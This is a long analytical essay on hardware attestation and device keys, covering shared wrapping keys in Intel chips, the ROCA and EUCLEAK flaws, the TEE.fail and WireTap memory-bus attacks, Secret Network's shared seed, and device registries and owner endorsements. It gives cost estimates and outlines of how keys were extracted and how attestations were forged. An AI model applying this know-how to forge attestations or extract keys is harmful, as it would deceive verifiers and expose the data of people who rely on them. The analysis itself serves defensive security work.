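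The tag can't stop a person who controls the security module. The manufacturer can compare the number of certificates with the number of working chips, but a dishonest operator could certify extra keys and record the missing chips as rejects. A list of delivered chips is a better check. Buyers can challenge each chip on delivery and report its public key, and verifiers can then refuse any key not on the list. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows a version of this, in which chips sign their own certificates and verifiers look them up in a device registry. A registry can also remove one chip without affecting the others.

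Neither the count nor the registry reveals a copied key. If a factory worker records the seed of a real chip, the chip still reaches its buyer, answers the challenge and enters the registry. The worker can sign as that chip for as long as it stays in the registry.

CHIPS Alliance lists fake seeds from a malicious manufacturer as a threat. It counters this by encrypting the seed with the wrapping key in the circuit logic, so someone who knows only the fuse values can't compute the device secret. This helps against a production-line worker unless that worker also has the wrapping key. The specification treats the factory's security procedures as critical but doesn't cover them.

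### Randomness that the owner adds

Caliptra also lets the chip's owner add random bits after delivery, so that nobody in the factory can know them. Its designers call these bits field entropy. The chip uses them in a chain of derived secrets that follows DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, an industry standard for device identities:

c₁ = KDF(U)
c₂ = KDF(c₁, E)
c₃ = KDF(c₂, h₁)
c₄ = KDF(c₃, h₂).

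Here *U* is the unique device secret, *E* is the field entropy, and h₁ and h₂ are the measurements of the first and second firmware to run. Each secret produces a key pair, and each private key signs a certificate for the next public key. The factory certifies only the key from c₁.

Caliptra's hardware and early firmware make each secret inaccessible before they start the next stage, so an attacker who takes over the last firmware stage can get at most c₄. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw, h₂ changes and the new c₄ is unrelated to the stolen one. However, an attacker who obtains *U* can calculate every key that doesn't depend on field entropy. OpenTitan derives an owner's identity in a similar way and requires its firmware to erase the seed and private key before the next boot stage.

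Suppose a factory worker copied *U* and the owner later added *E*. The worker can't calculate c₂, so the chip's current keys are safe. But the worker can still use the private key that belongs to c₁ to certify a false second key. A verifier that checks only the certificate chain will accept it. Field entropy prevents this attack only if the verifier recorded the chip's real second public key after delivery.

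The amount of entropy also matters. CHIPS Alliance provides four 64-bit slots that the owner can fill separately. If the owner fills only one, a worker who knows *U* can try all 2⁶⁴ values and compare each resulting public key with the real one. A thousand machines each testing a billion values per second could try them all in about 213 days. Filling a second slot at the same time would make the search infeasible, but leaves fewer slots for changing the identity later.

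CHIPS Alliance presents renewable identities as a benefit when a chip changes hands, because the new owner need not take over the previous owner's identity. A verifier that has to follow a chip from owner to owner needs an identity that stays the same, so it would have to use the factory-certified one. Field entropy protects honest owners from the manufacturer, but it does not restrain an owner who attacks the chip, because the owner is the one who adds the entropy.

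### Random numbers that attackers could guess

Many devices generate keys soon after they are first switched on, when they may have collected very little randomness. Suppose a million chips use a generator that looks sound but has only 2³² possible starting states. The expected number of pairs of chips with the same key is about

(10⁶)² / (2 × 2³²) ≈ 116.

An attacker could also generate all 4.3 billion possible keys on a computer and compare them with the public keys of the chips.

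Partial repetition can be just as bad. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. If one device has 101 × 103 = 10,403 and another has 101 × 107 = 10,807, anyone can find the common factor, 101, almost instantly and then compute both private keys. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger and colleagues tested public keys from across the internet this way and obtained the private keys of 0.5% of TLS servers. Many of those keys belonged to routers and similar devices that had generated their own keys with too little randomness.

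A more serious case for secure chips came in 2017, when Nemec, Sys and colleagues published *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, about a flaw that became known as ROCA. The German chipmaker Infineon supplied a software library that let smart cards and trusted platform modules generate their own RSA keys. To save time, the library built each prime with the formula

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and *k* and *a* are random numbers. The formula makes sure that *p* is not divisible by any small prime, but it also leaves out most of the primes that a sound generator could choose.

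If *M* were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave 48 different remainders when divided by *M*, but the powers of 65537 would leave only 12. The product of two primes generated from those powers also leaves one of the same 12 remainders, so the public key shows signs of the flaw. With the library's much larger *M*, anyone could recognise a weak key almost with certainty. In a 256-bit prime, which the library used for its shortest keys, the formula left only about 99 bits of randomness.

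The mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown in the 1990s how to find a secret prime quickly from partial information about it, such as its remainder after division by a large enough number. Nemec and colleagues guessed the remainder and tried Coppersmith's method, repeating both steps until a guess worked. A 2,048-bit key required at most about 20 billion guesses, or 141 years on one processor core. Because the guesses are independent, an attacker could spread them over thousands of rented computers for $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80.

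Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 identity cards with the flaw, which citizens used to sign contracts and log in to government services. The cards had generated their own keys, but an attacker needed only the public key to compute the private key. In November 2017 the government suspended the affected cards' certificates. The cards also supported elliptic-curve keys, so holders could keep their cards and load new keys online or at a government office.

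Each of these keys still had a blast radius of one card, because breaking one didn't help an attacker break the next. Breaking all 750,000 would have cost $15 billion to $30 billion at the published prices, but an attacker would have wanted only a few valuable ones. The government couldn't know which, so it had to suspend all of them, as it would have done after a shared key leaked.

### One signature algorithm for every chip

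Even perfectly random keys depend on an algorithm that all the chips share. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies said in a joint statement published by the NSA that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

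Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the affected algorithms, so no software update can remove them. They don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA. The companies are withholding their methods, so the public doesn't know how much an attack would cost.

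The likely target is elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this because the NSA gave instructions to look for such curves, including the widely used P-256, but accepted RSA and the larger P-384 curve as temporary measures. The inference is not certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that the US government doesn't currently approve any of them for its national security systems. However, browser makers have since acted against P-256 in particular. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use it from 15 March 2027.

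Google's choice to start with certificate authorities makes sense for chips too. If breaking one P-256 key cost, for example, $1 million, forging 10,000 chip identities by breaking device keys would cost $10 billion. Breaking one of the manufacturer's certificate-signing keys would cost $1 million and let the attacker certify any number of false keys. Intel's current attestation scheme for data centres uses P-256 both for its processors' keys and for the certificates above them. A verifier that keeps its own list of device public keys would reject the false certificates, but the attacker could still pay to break any key on the list.

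An attack of this kind would not require physical access to a chip, but it might still cost more than extraction. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) estimates that extracting a private key from a trusted platform module costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, close to the illustrative $20,000 in the cost formula. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in hardware may still be safer than a stronger key on a disk, but Garrett couldn't say whether it does.

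Changing the algorithm is harder in a chip than in a browser. According to Garrett, most trusted platform modules more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which signs much more slowly. If a chip's firmware can be extended, the chip could derive a new key from the same secret in its fuses, because breaking the old signing key doesn't reveal that secret. But the verifier also needs a reason to trust the new public key. The chip could sign it with the old key, but only while the old key is still secure. Intel kept its provisioning keys, so it could calculate the new public keys itself and certify them without any message from the processors.

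Caliptra is in a better position because it has certificates for both P-384 and ML-DSA keys. Under its threat model, any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security gives no protection, and by NIST's estimates P-256 had exactly 128 before the recent discoveries. Using two algorithms protects against an unexpected weakness in one only if the verifier requires both signatures, because a forger can choose the weaker algorithm if the verifier accepts either.

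### Flaws in the chip itself

An attacker may not need to break the algorithm if the chip leaks its key while using it. All chips of one model have the same leak, as with the supply-voltage attacks on AMD's processors. This is consistent with the four premises, but it can make it easy to extract the key from each additional chip.

YubiKeys contain both unique and shared keys, so the two can be compared directly. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which described another flaw in Infineon's software. The time the chip took for one step of an elliptic-curve signature depended on a secret number, and the researchers recovered the private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. The attack required about €11,000 worth of equipment and physical possession of the device.

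An attacker who uses this flaw to extract a YubiKey's key for one website exposes one person's account on that site. Extracting the device's attestation key lets the attacker pass off counterfeits as genuine YubiKeys from the same production batch. Owners of affected devices could not install a fix because a YubiKey's firmware can't be updated.

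## Unique keys encrypted under one shared key: Intel's fuses

Many Intel chips use a shared key to protect their unique keys, whereas a YubiKey uses the two kinds of key for separate jobs. Each Intel chip has its own secrets in its fuses, and Intel encrypts them with a wrapping key that is the same in every chip of a generation. To impersonate one of these chips, an attacker needs both its fuse values and the wrapping key. By 2026 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, had announced the extraction of both from some of Intel's low-cost processors.

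### Why Intel encrypts the fuses

Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes how unique keys are encrypted under a shared key in the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor inside Intel's chips that runs its own firmware and has unrestricted access to the computer's memory. The engine's fuses hold both a 256-bit chipset key, from which it derives its working keys, and the private key it uses for EPID attestation.

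Intel generates these secrets in a separate facility, probably a secure server connected to the production line. The facility encrypts them with AES, a standard cipher, and the factory burns the encrypted values into the fuses. An attacker who taps the connection to the factory or opens a finished chip therefore gets nothing usable. Fuses can be read with an electron microscope because burning one visibly changes its structure. Reading them this way destroys the chip, but if the secrets were unencrypted, the attacker could still use them to impersonate it, for example to a video service that sends films only to genuine Intel hardware.

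Let Rᵢ be the root secret of chip *i* and *W* the wrapping key. The factory writes

Xᵢ = E(W, Rᵢ)

to the fuses, where *E* is the encryption. When the chip starts, it decrypts Xᵢ to get Rᵢ back. It then derives many of its working keys from Rᵢ and its firmware's security version number *v*:

Kᵢ = KDF(Rᵢ, v).

A toy cipher shows why an attacker needs both the fuse value and *W*. Suppose that encryption means adding *W* and keeping the last two digits. If *W* is 64 and two chips have the root secrets 23 and 71, their fuses contain 87 and 35. Reading 87 from the first chip reveals nothing about its root secret, which could be any number from 0 to 99. Knowing only that *W* is 64 doesn't help either, because the attacker has no fuse value to decrypt. An attacker with both numbers can subtract 64 from 87 to get 23, but still knows nothing about the second chip's root secret.

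An attacker who has only the wrapping key W, or only one chip's fuse values X₁, cannot forge any attestations. An attacker who has both can forge attestations for that chip but no other. In the notation for sets of secrets, A({W}) = 0, A({X₁}) = 0 and A({W, X₁}) = 1.

Unlike AES, the toy cipher lets anyone who learned the first chip's root secret in some other way find *W* by subtracting 23 from 87. With AES, they would have to search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a leak of one chip's decrypted secrets doesn't reveal the wrapping key.

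### Separate wrapping keys for the management engine and SGX

Intel uses this design at least twice in the same chip. The management engine has the fuse encryption key, and the main processor's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) have the global wrapping key.

The management engine's hardware calculates the fuse encryption key from a 384-bit number in the circuit logic and a 128-bit number in read-only memory. Firmware can use the key through the hardware but can't read it. All chips of a generation have the same two numbers, so they have the same key.

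The global wrapping key is less well documented. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) used two patents to fill gaps in Intel's manuals. Drawing on such work, Lauverjat's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* describes a 128-bit AES key in the processor's circuitry, shared by all chips made with the same masks. The key encrypts each processor's root provisioning key and root seal key.

| | Fuse encryption key | Global wrapping key |
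|---|---|---|
| What it encrypts | The management engine's chipset key and EPID private key | The two SGX root keys |
| Encrypted fuse values extracted | From 2021, on Apollo Lake and later Gemini Lake | August 2024, on Gemini Lake |
| Wrapping key extracted | Reported March 2025, for both generations | Announced March 2026, for Gemini Lake |

Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake are Intel's code names for two generations of low-power processors. Ermolov published Gemini Lake's fuse encryption key a year before he announced its global wrapping key, which suggests that the fuse encryption key alone was not enough to obtain the wrapping key.

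### From encrypted fuses to wrapping keys

In 2021 Positive Technologies worked with Intel to limit the damage from a hardware flaw that exposed the management engine's encrypted fuse values. Intel could not fix the flaw in existing chips, so it released updates that made the flaw harder to exploit.

On 26 August 2024 Ermolov announced on X that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor and that the root seal key was also compromised. He wrote that the two keys together were the foundation of trust for SGX. Intel (2024) replied three days later that the key was still encrypted, that an attacker would have to break the encryption to misuse it, and that even then "it would only apply to the individual system under attack".

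Lauverjat, who works for Mithril Security, agreed that the extracted values were useless without the global wrapping key. Mithril had built a product on SGX, so it had a reason to reassure its customers. But Lauverjat also pointed out that while software updates could stop an attacker from reading the fuses in future, nobody could change the values already read, so the attestation of those processors now depended entirely on the wrapping key. Lauverjat thought that reading that key from the circuitry would be far harder than reading fuses, and that a software flaw was the more realistic danger.

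The first wrapping key to be extracted was the management engine's, known as the fuse encryption key. In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported that it had extracted this key from one Apollo Lake chip and one Gemini Lake chip, and it published both keys. According to its report, the management engine's firmware had given the key the weaker of two protection settings, which allowed someone in control of the firmware to work out the key. The stronger setting would have prevented this, but Positive Technologies thinks Intel's developers avoided it because they wrongly believed it would stop the firmware from reading the decrypted EPID key.

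On 31 March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the global wrapping key from a Gemini Lake processor. The encryption Intel had relied on in its reply 19 months earlier no longer protected the SGX root keys he had read.

Intel (2026) responded on 8 April that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, which it had sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron J and N series processors. According to Intel, Ermolov had physical access to the computers he tested, and they lacked the latest updates and recommended write protection for their firmware. He had used flaws from as far back as 2017 to reach a debugging state meant for Intel's own engineers. Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), was not affected.

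Intel also added the wrapping key to an existing security advisory, under the title "Use of Default Cryptographic Key". In the version revised in April 2026 (Intel, 2022), Intel credits Ermolov and plans no further mitigations. It rates the flaw as medium because an attack requires physical access, administrator rights and special knowledge, but it scores the potential harm to other systems as high. That fits a forged attestation, which deceives a verifier on another computer. The scoring system doesn't account for how many chips share the key.

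Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if their attestation ever failed completely, which would make verifiers reject them automatically. Intel instead made what it called "informational changes" to its attestation service for the original Gemini Lake model, so that the service's data refer to the advisory. Its notice mentions no revocation. Intel did update its revocation lists after TEE.fail, an attack in which academic researchers built a program that produced false attestations with a genuine SGX key. Gemini Lake chips are common in cheap laptops and mini PCs but not in servers, so few services may depend on their attestations. Even so, the operator of any verifier that still accepts them has to decide what to do.

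### Exposed chips and less protected chips

Ermolov's extractions exposed the chips whose fuses he had read. Every other chip of the same generation lost a layer of protection, but an attacker still has to read its fuses to learn its root secrets. If an attacker has read the fuses of *j* of the generation's *N* chips, extracting the wrapping key raises the blast radius from 0 to j/N, whereas extracting a fleet key would raise it to 1.

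The loss is permanent for an exposed chip. Intel normally responds to a firmware flaw by raising the security version number, which changes the derived keys, much as on AMD's server processors. But an attacker who has Rᵢ can calculate the new keys as easily as the chip can, including those for versions Intel has not released yet.

An attacker who has a chip's SGX root provisioning key can forge SGX attestations, and one who has its root seal key can decrypt data that the chip's protected programs have stored. The management engine's chipset key exposes the contents of the engine's built-in trusted platform module, which protects disk encryption on many laptops. The engine's EPID key produces anonymous attestations, so a verifier may not notice that many of them come from one stolen key.

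Most owners are more concerned with the less protected chips, because theirs is probably one of them. An attacker could get the encrypted fuse values of such a chip in at least three ways:

- The attacker could use the old flaws on a computer that its manufacturer configured badly or nobody has updated.
- The attacker could take the chip apart and read its fuses under a microscope. Intel's updates do nothing to prevent this.
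- The attacker could have recorded the encrypted values earlier, from the chip itself or on their way to the factory line. There is no evidence that anyone tapped the factory, but a recording from years ago would be readable now that the fuse encryption key is public.

The third possibility, specific to this design, is that a chip can become exposed when someone publishes the wrapping key, even if no attacker has touched the chip for years. Restricting access to it afterwards won't help.

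Wrapping also gives no protection against the manufacturer, which chose the key. Positive Technologies argues that Intel engineers could use a special debugging module, which the firmware in ordinary computers doesn't include, to read any machine's fuse secrets. Its researchers inferred this from the start-up code, which leaves the secrets accessible while such a module runs. They have never seen the module, so it isn't known what Intel uses it for. Because of this possible access, Positive Technologies advises against relying on Intel's built-in trusted platform module for disk encryption.

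### Whether Intel or the researcher is right

Positive Technologies describes the result of its work on the management engine as a "complete security breach" of the affected platforms, and says that Intel rejected its report of the problem. Positive Technologies bases its case mainly on how the hardware works. The wrapping key is the same throughout a generation, so it only has to be extracted once. The root secrets are in fuses, so nobody can replace them, and the flaws that exposed them are in the silicon. Intel has stopped making the chips, but they are still used in cars, e-readers and mini PCs.

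In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel says it had already issued mitigations for every flaw the researchers used. It says computers with current firmware are safe if their manufacturers also completed the last steps of production, which include locking the firmware against changes and turning on a hardware check of its version. When Positive Technologies reported a way to get into an Apollo Lake computer without using the older flaws, Intel found that the computer's manufacturer had skipped these steps.

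Intel and the researchers disagree less about the facts than about which chips count as broken. There is little reason to doubt the extraction, even though the US government put Positive Technologies on an embargo list in 2021, because Intel gave the flaw its own entry and credited Ermolov. Intel has good grounds for saying that a thief can't simply repeat the attack on a stolen, properly configured laptop. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* similarly considered the 2024 announcement irrelevant to current servers, because Ermolov had worked on a discontinued, low-cost Celeron.

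But Intel's defence is weak when the attacker owns the computer, because the owner has physical access and can choose which computer to attack. If a verifier accepts any genuine Gemini Lake chip, an attacker needs only one badly configured mini PC, perhaps bought second-hand. If the verifier insists on a particular chip in a properly configured machine, Intel's precautions do make the attack harder, and the attacker may need a microscope. Positive Technologies also warns about suppliers, because a company that assembles or repairs a computer has physical access before the buyer does.

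Ordinary owners can do little about the configuration beyond checking it with CHIPSEC, a free tool Intel recommends, because the manufacturer has to carry out the production steps. Even a perfect configuration would protect only the encrypted fuse values and would not make the wrapping key secret again.

"Broken for the generation" is therefore accurate for the wrapping layer and for any verifier that accepts every chip of that generation. To impersonate a specific Gemini Lake chip, however, an attacker must still get that chip's fuse values first.

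The extracted keys should not work on Intel's server processors, which have different circuits. Positive Technologies warns that newer management engines store the fuse encryption key with the same weakness, which could become critical if someone found a new way to run code on them. Bryant (2026), Intel's head of incident response, writes in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that outside researchers have found no break of this kind on Intel's latest platforms. The article compares Intel favourably with AMD, its main competitor. The lack of a published break is also weak evidence that the keys are safe, because an attacker who extracted one could keep it secret. Outsiders have also obtained attestation keys from current Intel server processors by attacking the memory, without needing a wrapping key.

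Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s, so the question will remain relevant for several years.

### How much protection a shared wrapping key adds

The cost formula shows where a wrapping key helps. If *F* and *c* now cover only reading the encrypted fuses, and extracting the wrapping key costs *D*, an attacker who wants to forge *m* chip identities pays

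cost = F + D + c × m.

*D* appears only once, however many chips the attacker wants. Suppose development costs $5 million and each repeat costs $20,000, as before, and extracting the wrapping key costs $2 million. Forging one identity then costs $7.02 million instead of $5.02 million, an increase of 40%. Forging 10,000 identities costs $207 million instead of $205 million, an increase of 1%.

Unique keys do little to stop an attacker who needs just one identity, and this is where a shared wrapping key helps most. But once somebody publishes the wrapping key, it adds no protection, because *D* is then zero for everyone else. Unique keys still help after that, provided that reading each chip's fuses remains expensive.

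The formula also assumes that the attacker has to break each layer separately. On Gemini Lake, breaking each layer required its own flaw, but physical access and control of the debugging state helped with both. A wrapping key adds more protection if extracting it requires a different kind of attack from reading the fuses. Lauverjat expected a key in the circuit logic to provide this separation, because reading it under a microscope would take much more expensive equipment. But the chip has to use the key every time it starts, and Ermolov found a way to extract it from a working chip.

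Intel could have limited how many chips depended on each wrapping key. The fuse encryption key depends partly on a number in read-only memory, so a new version of that memory could have given later production runs a new key. The factory would have had to encrypt the secrets for those chips under the new key. Extracting one key would then have weakened one production run instead of the whole generation.

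A manufacturer can also avoid a shared wrapping key by having each chip generate its own secret, so that no secret has to be encrypted on its way to the factory. To protect the secret from someone who reads the fuses with a microscope, the chip could encrypt it with a key from a physically unclonable function. An attacker who extracted that key would learn nothing about any other chip's wrapping key.

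A manufacturer that uses a shared wrapping key should work out the cost of attacking each further chip as though the fuses were unencrypted. The fuses must be hard to read, because the encryption stops protecting every chip in a generation once someone extracts the wrapping key from one of them. A verifier should make the same assumption as soon as it learns of such an extraction, but it may not learn in time. Intel found out from a social media post that someone had extracted its global wrapping key, and an intelligence agency or smuggler who had done the same would have had no reason to disclose it.

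## What one stolen device key can forge

Even where each chip's key must be extracted separately, as on Gemini Lake, many verifiers accept any genuine chip. An attacker can deceive all of them with the key from whichever chip is easiest to open.

### Membership checks and registry checks

A verifier can run a membership check, which tests only that an attestation comes from some genuine chip, or a registry check, which tests that it comes from a particular listed chip with a recorded owner and place.

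Suppose a million server processors each have their own key, and a dishonest hosting company has extracted the key from one of them. A hospital hires the company to analyse patient records. The hospital's software sends the records to any machine that attests that it is running the approved program on a genuine processor. The company uses the stolen key to forge this attestation on an ordinary PC. The forgery passes every check, so the software sends the records to the PC, where the company can read them.

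A second hospital keeps a list of 200 processors in a data centre that its staff have inspected. It makes the same checks and then looks on its list for the identifier from the processor's certificate. Number 7 isn't on the list, so the hospital rejects the attestation. If number 7 were on the list, the forgery would pass, but the company would have to extract a separate key for each of the other 199 processors it wanted to pose as.

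The registry check adds the condition ID(*Q*) ∈ *L* to the usual checks of the signature, the certificate chain and the measurement. Here *Q* is the chip's public key, ID(*Q*) is the identifier in its certificate and *L* is the list.

Number 7's key has a blast radius of one in a million against both hospitals, but the number of verifiers the company can deceive with it depends on which check they make. If 500 services accept these processors and all of them make membership checks, the company can deceive all 500. If 400 of them switch to lists that leave out number 7, the company can still deceive the other 100.

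A membership check is also only as strong as the weakest chip that passes it. An attacker needs only one identity, so a forgery costs F + c for the accepted model that is cheapest to break. If a verifier accepts ten models, and nine cost $5 million to break but the tenth costs $1,000, a forgery costs $1,000.

### TEE.fail and WireTap

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported extracting a certification key from an Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas like those of SGX and TDX.) They built the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With physical access to the server, they worked out the key from the signals between its processor and memory. The server was fully updated, and Intel's checks gave it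 the highest status, UpToDate.

Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) for each processor. Intel's software on the machine uses the PCK to sign an attestation key, then uses the attestation key to sign statements. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK and used it to sign an attestation key they had made. They could then sign any SGX or TDX statement on any computer, without a protected environment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level. A verifier with a list of approved measurements would have caught that one, but a forger can also write in approved values.

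The researchers also used a stolen key against Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on a graphics processor (GPU) from the owner of the computer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this feature needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor. A customer therefore checks two statements, one from each processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the main processor's statement and, without extracting a key from a GPU, presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications without any protection, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and both passed the checks.

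Researchers extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The stolen key exposes the customer's secrets but doesn't let anyone forge AMD's attestations. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can forge SGX and TDX attestations after such an attack because Intel's design holds attestation keys in main memory.

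A related attack, WireTap, became public four weeks before TEE.fail. It worked on SGX servers with an older type of memory, also cost less than $1,000 and took under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual essay. The researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain networks. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret that the network gives its members.

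The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, so an owner repeating it on 10,000 servers would need 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person, if fitting the equipment took no extra time. In the cost table for a million chips, this attack is closer to the column with a repeat cost of $100 than to the one with $20,000. Unique keys therefore do little to protect these processors from their owner.

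Neither manufacturer plans to fix the problem. Intel's notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), says such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The weakness is in the circuits that encrypt the memory, and Intel told the researchers that microcode can't change them. Intel's older version of SGX for PCs encrypted memory in a way that resisted this attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

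The manufacturers' position makes sense for the guarded, locked data centres these products are meant for. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that an attestation contains no evidence that the processor is in such a place. Many customers also use the technology because they don't trust the operator, and for them the manufacturers have excluded the main threat.

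### Secrets that software hands out after attestation

Unique keys in the hardware don't help much if the software gives every attested machine the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private, works this way. Its validators, the computers that run the network, process transactions inside SGX. When a new validator attests successfully, it receives a 32-byte number called the consensus seed, from which it can calculate the network's decryption keys. All the validators have the same seed, so it is a fleet secret even though their processors have separate keys.

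In 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues registered a server with a known flaw as an ordinary validator and extracted the seed (*SGX.Fail*). They could then decrypt every private transaction since the current version of the network began, though they tested this only on their own transactions. The seed can't sign attestations, so its blast radius is 0, but extracting it from one machine exposed every user's data.

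The number of machines makes this worse. If each of *n* validators has an independent chance *p* of losing its secrets in a year, the chance that the shared seed leaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 validators has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 63%. According to the Ritual essay, adding operators increases this risk but makes the results more reliable, because one honest operator is enough to notice a wrong answer.

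The researchers' website, SGX.Fail, describes how slowly the defences took effect. The flaw became public on 9 August 2022, but Intel's attestation service kept accepting affected machines to give manufacturers time to distribute updates. Secret Network blocked new registrations on 4 October, 56 days later. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before then had received an encrypted copy of the seed and could extract it years afterwards without contacting the network. The developers estimated that 4% of the registered validators were potentially vulnerable, but one would have been enough to expose the seed. They began work on a way to change the seed, which would protect later transactions but not earlier ones.

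Three years later, Chuang and colleagues obtained the network's master key again. They could have used a forged attestation, but instead they extracted a private key from the network's software on one node, so even a perfectly protected PCK would not have prevented the attack.

Van Schaik and colleagues found a similar problem in PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. Its maker, CyberLink, sends the keys that unlock discs only to computers that attest with SGX. The researchers extracted the attestation keys of one outdated laptop processor and used them to run CyberLink's software outside SGX. The server accepted the attestation as genuine and sent the disc keys. Anyone with these keys could play the discs without SGX.

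CyberLink's server accepted the laptop although Intel's attestation service reported it as out of date. Requiring updates would have shut out many customers, because PC motherboard makers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to publish updates for half of their products. CyberLink also could not do a registry check, because these processors signed with EPID in a mode that hides which processor made a signature.

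### Lists of known processors

When Secret Network reopened registration in November 2022, it accepted only processor types without the flaw. This restriction still only checks that a processor belongs to a group, though a smaller one. It helps when some models are safe, but not against TEE.fail, which works on the current server processors of both Intel and AMD.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter list of individual processors known to be in physically secure places. Such a list works even against someone who can forge statements. A thief with a stolen PCK can write anything into a statement except the processor's identity, because Intel's certificate ties the key to one processor's identifier. The thief can therefore pose only as the processor the key came from, which is not on the list.

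This protection fails if the thief had access to a listed processor before it reached the secure place. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod points out that someone could extract the key of a second-hand processor months or years before a customer installs it. Sakurai answers that the new owner should use Intel's factory reset when installing the machine. The reset gives the machine a new identity, and the new owner lists only that one.

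People who work in the data centre are another risk, since the attack takes only 15 minutes. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends putting the machine with a neutral host that gains nothing by cheating either side. It suggests cloud companies, which often don't disclose where their data centres are.

### Who vouches for the list

Intel has proposed that owners vouch for their own machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. Intel has released a tool to collect the identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It adds about five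 milliseconds to each check, and the owner can revoke a machine without waiting for the manufacturer.

An endorsement shows who owned the machine when the endorsement was signed. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an article by a company that runs blockchain services on protected servers, notes that a stolen machine keeps its identity if nobody resets it. The machine still passes until the endorsement expires or the owner revokes it. Bronk and colleagues make an expiry date compulsory and advise a short validity period, but Intel's tool sets five years by default. If a theft happens at a random time in that period and nobody notices, the thief can use the endorsement for two and a half years on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day endorsement.

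In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a protected program is running on hardware in a known provider's data centre. Owner endorsement is one form of it. According to the Ritual essay, Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but Google's standard TDX attestations carried no Google signature when the essay appeared. Its author could have started Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and obtained an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

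Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, confirm a processor's location in person instead of relying on the owner's word. They record it in a shared register, and a majority of members must approve each addition. The Ritual essay argues that this is too laborious for large numbers of processors. The alliance also plans automated checks and continuous monitoring, but only the visits were in operation when the essay appeared.

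Critics object that a list only moves the trust to whoever compiles it. The essay concedes that "using endorsements means trusting the endorser", and a reader asked whether its conclusion was that people should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that attestation leaves out physical custody, which a cloud company can supply. Flashbots adds that customers already depend on the cloud company not to attack its own machines, so an endorsement at least identifies the company they depend on.

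The critics are right that the trust remains, but a list greatly reduces the number of people who can abuse it. Only the list's compiler or someone with access to a listed machine can cheat, whereas anyone with a processor and $1,000 worth of equipment can cheat a membership check. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That is reasonable for ordinary fraud but weaker against a government, which can order a company to cooperate in secret. According to the essay, American authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

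An owner's endorsement of its machines helps a customer who trusts the owner and fears impostors. It is useless to a verifier who suspects the owner, because a dishonest owner can extract its machines' keys and still truthfully endorse the machines. That verifier needs someone else to compile the list of endorsed machines.

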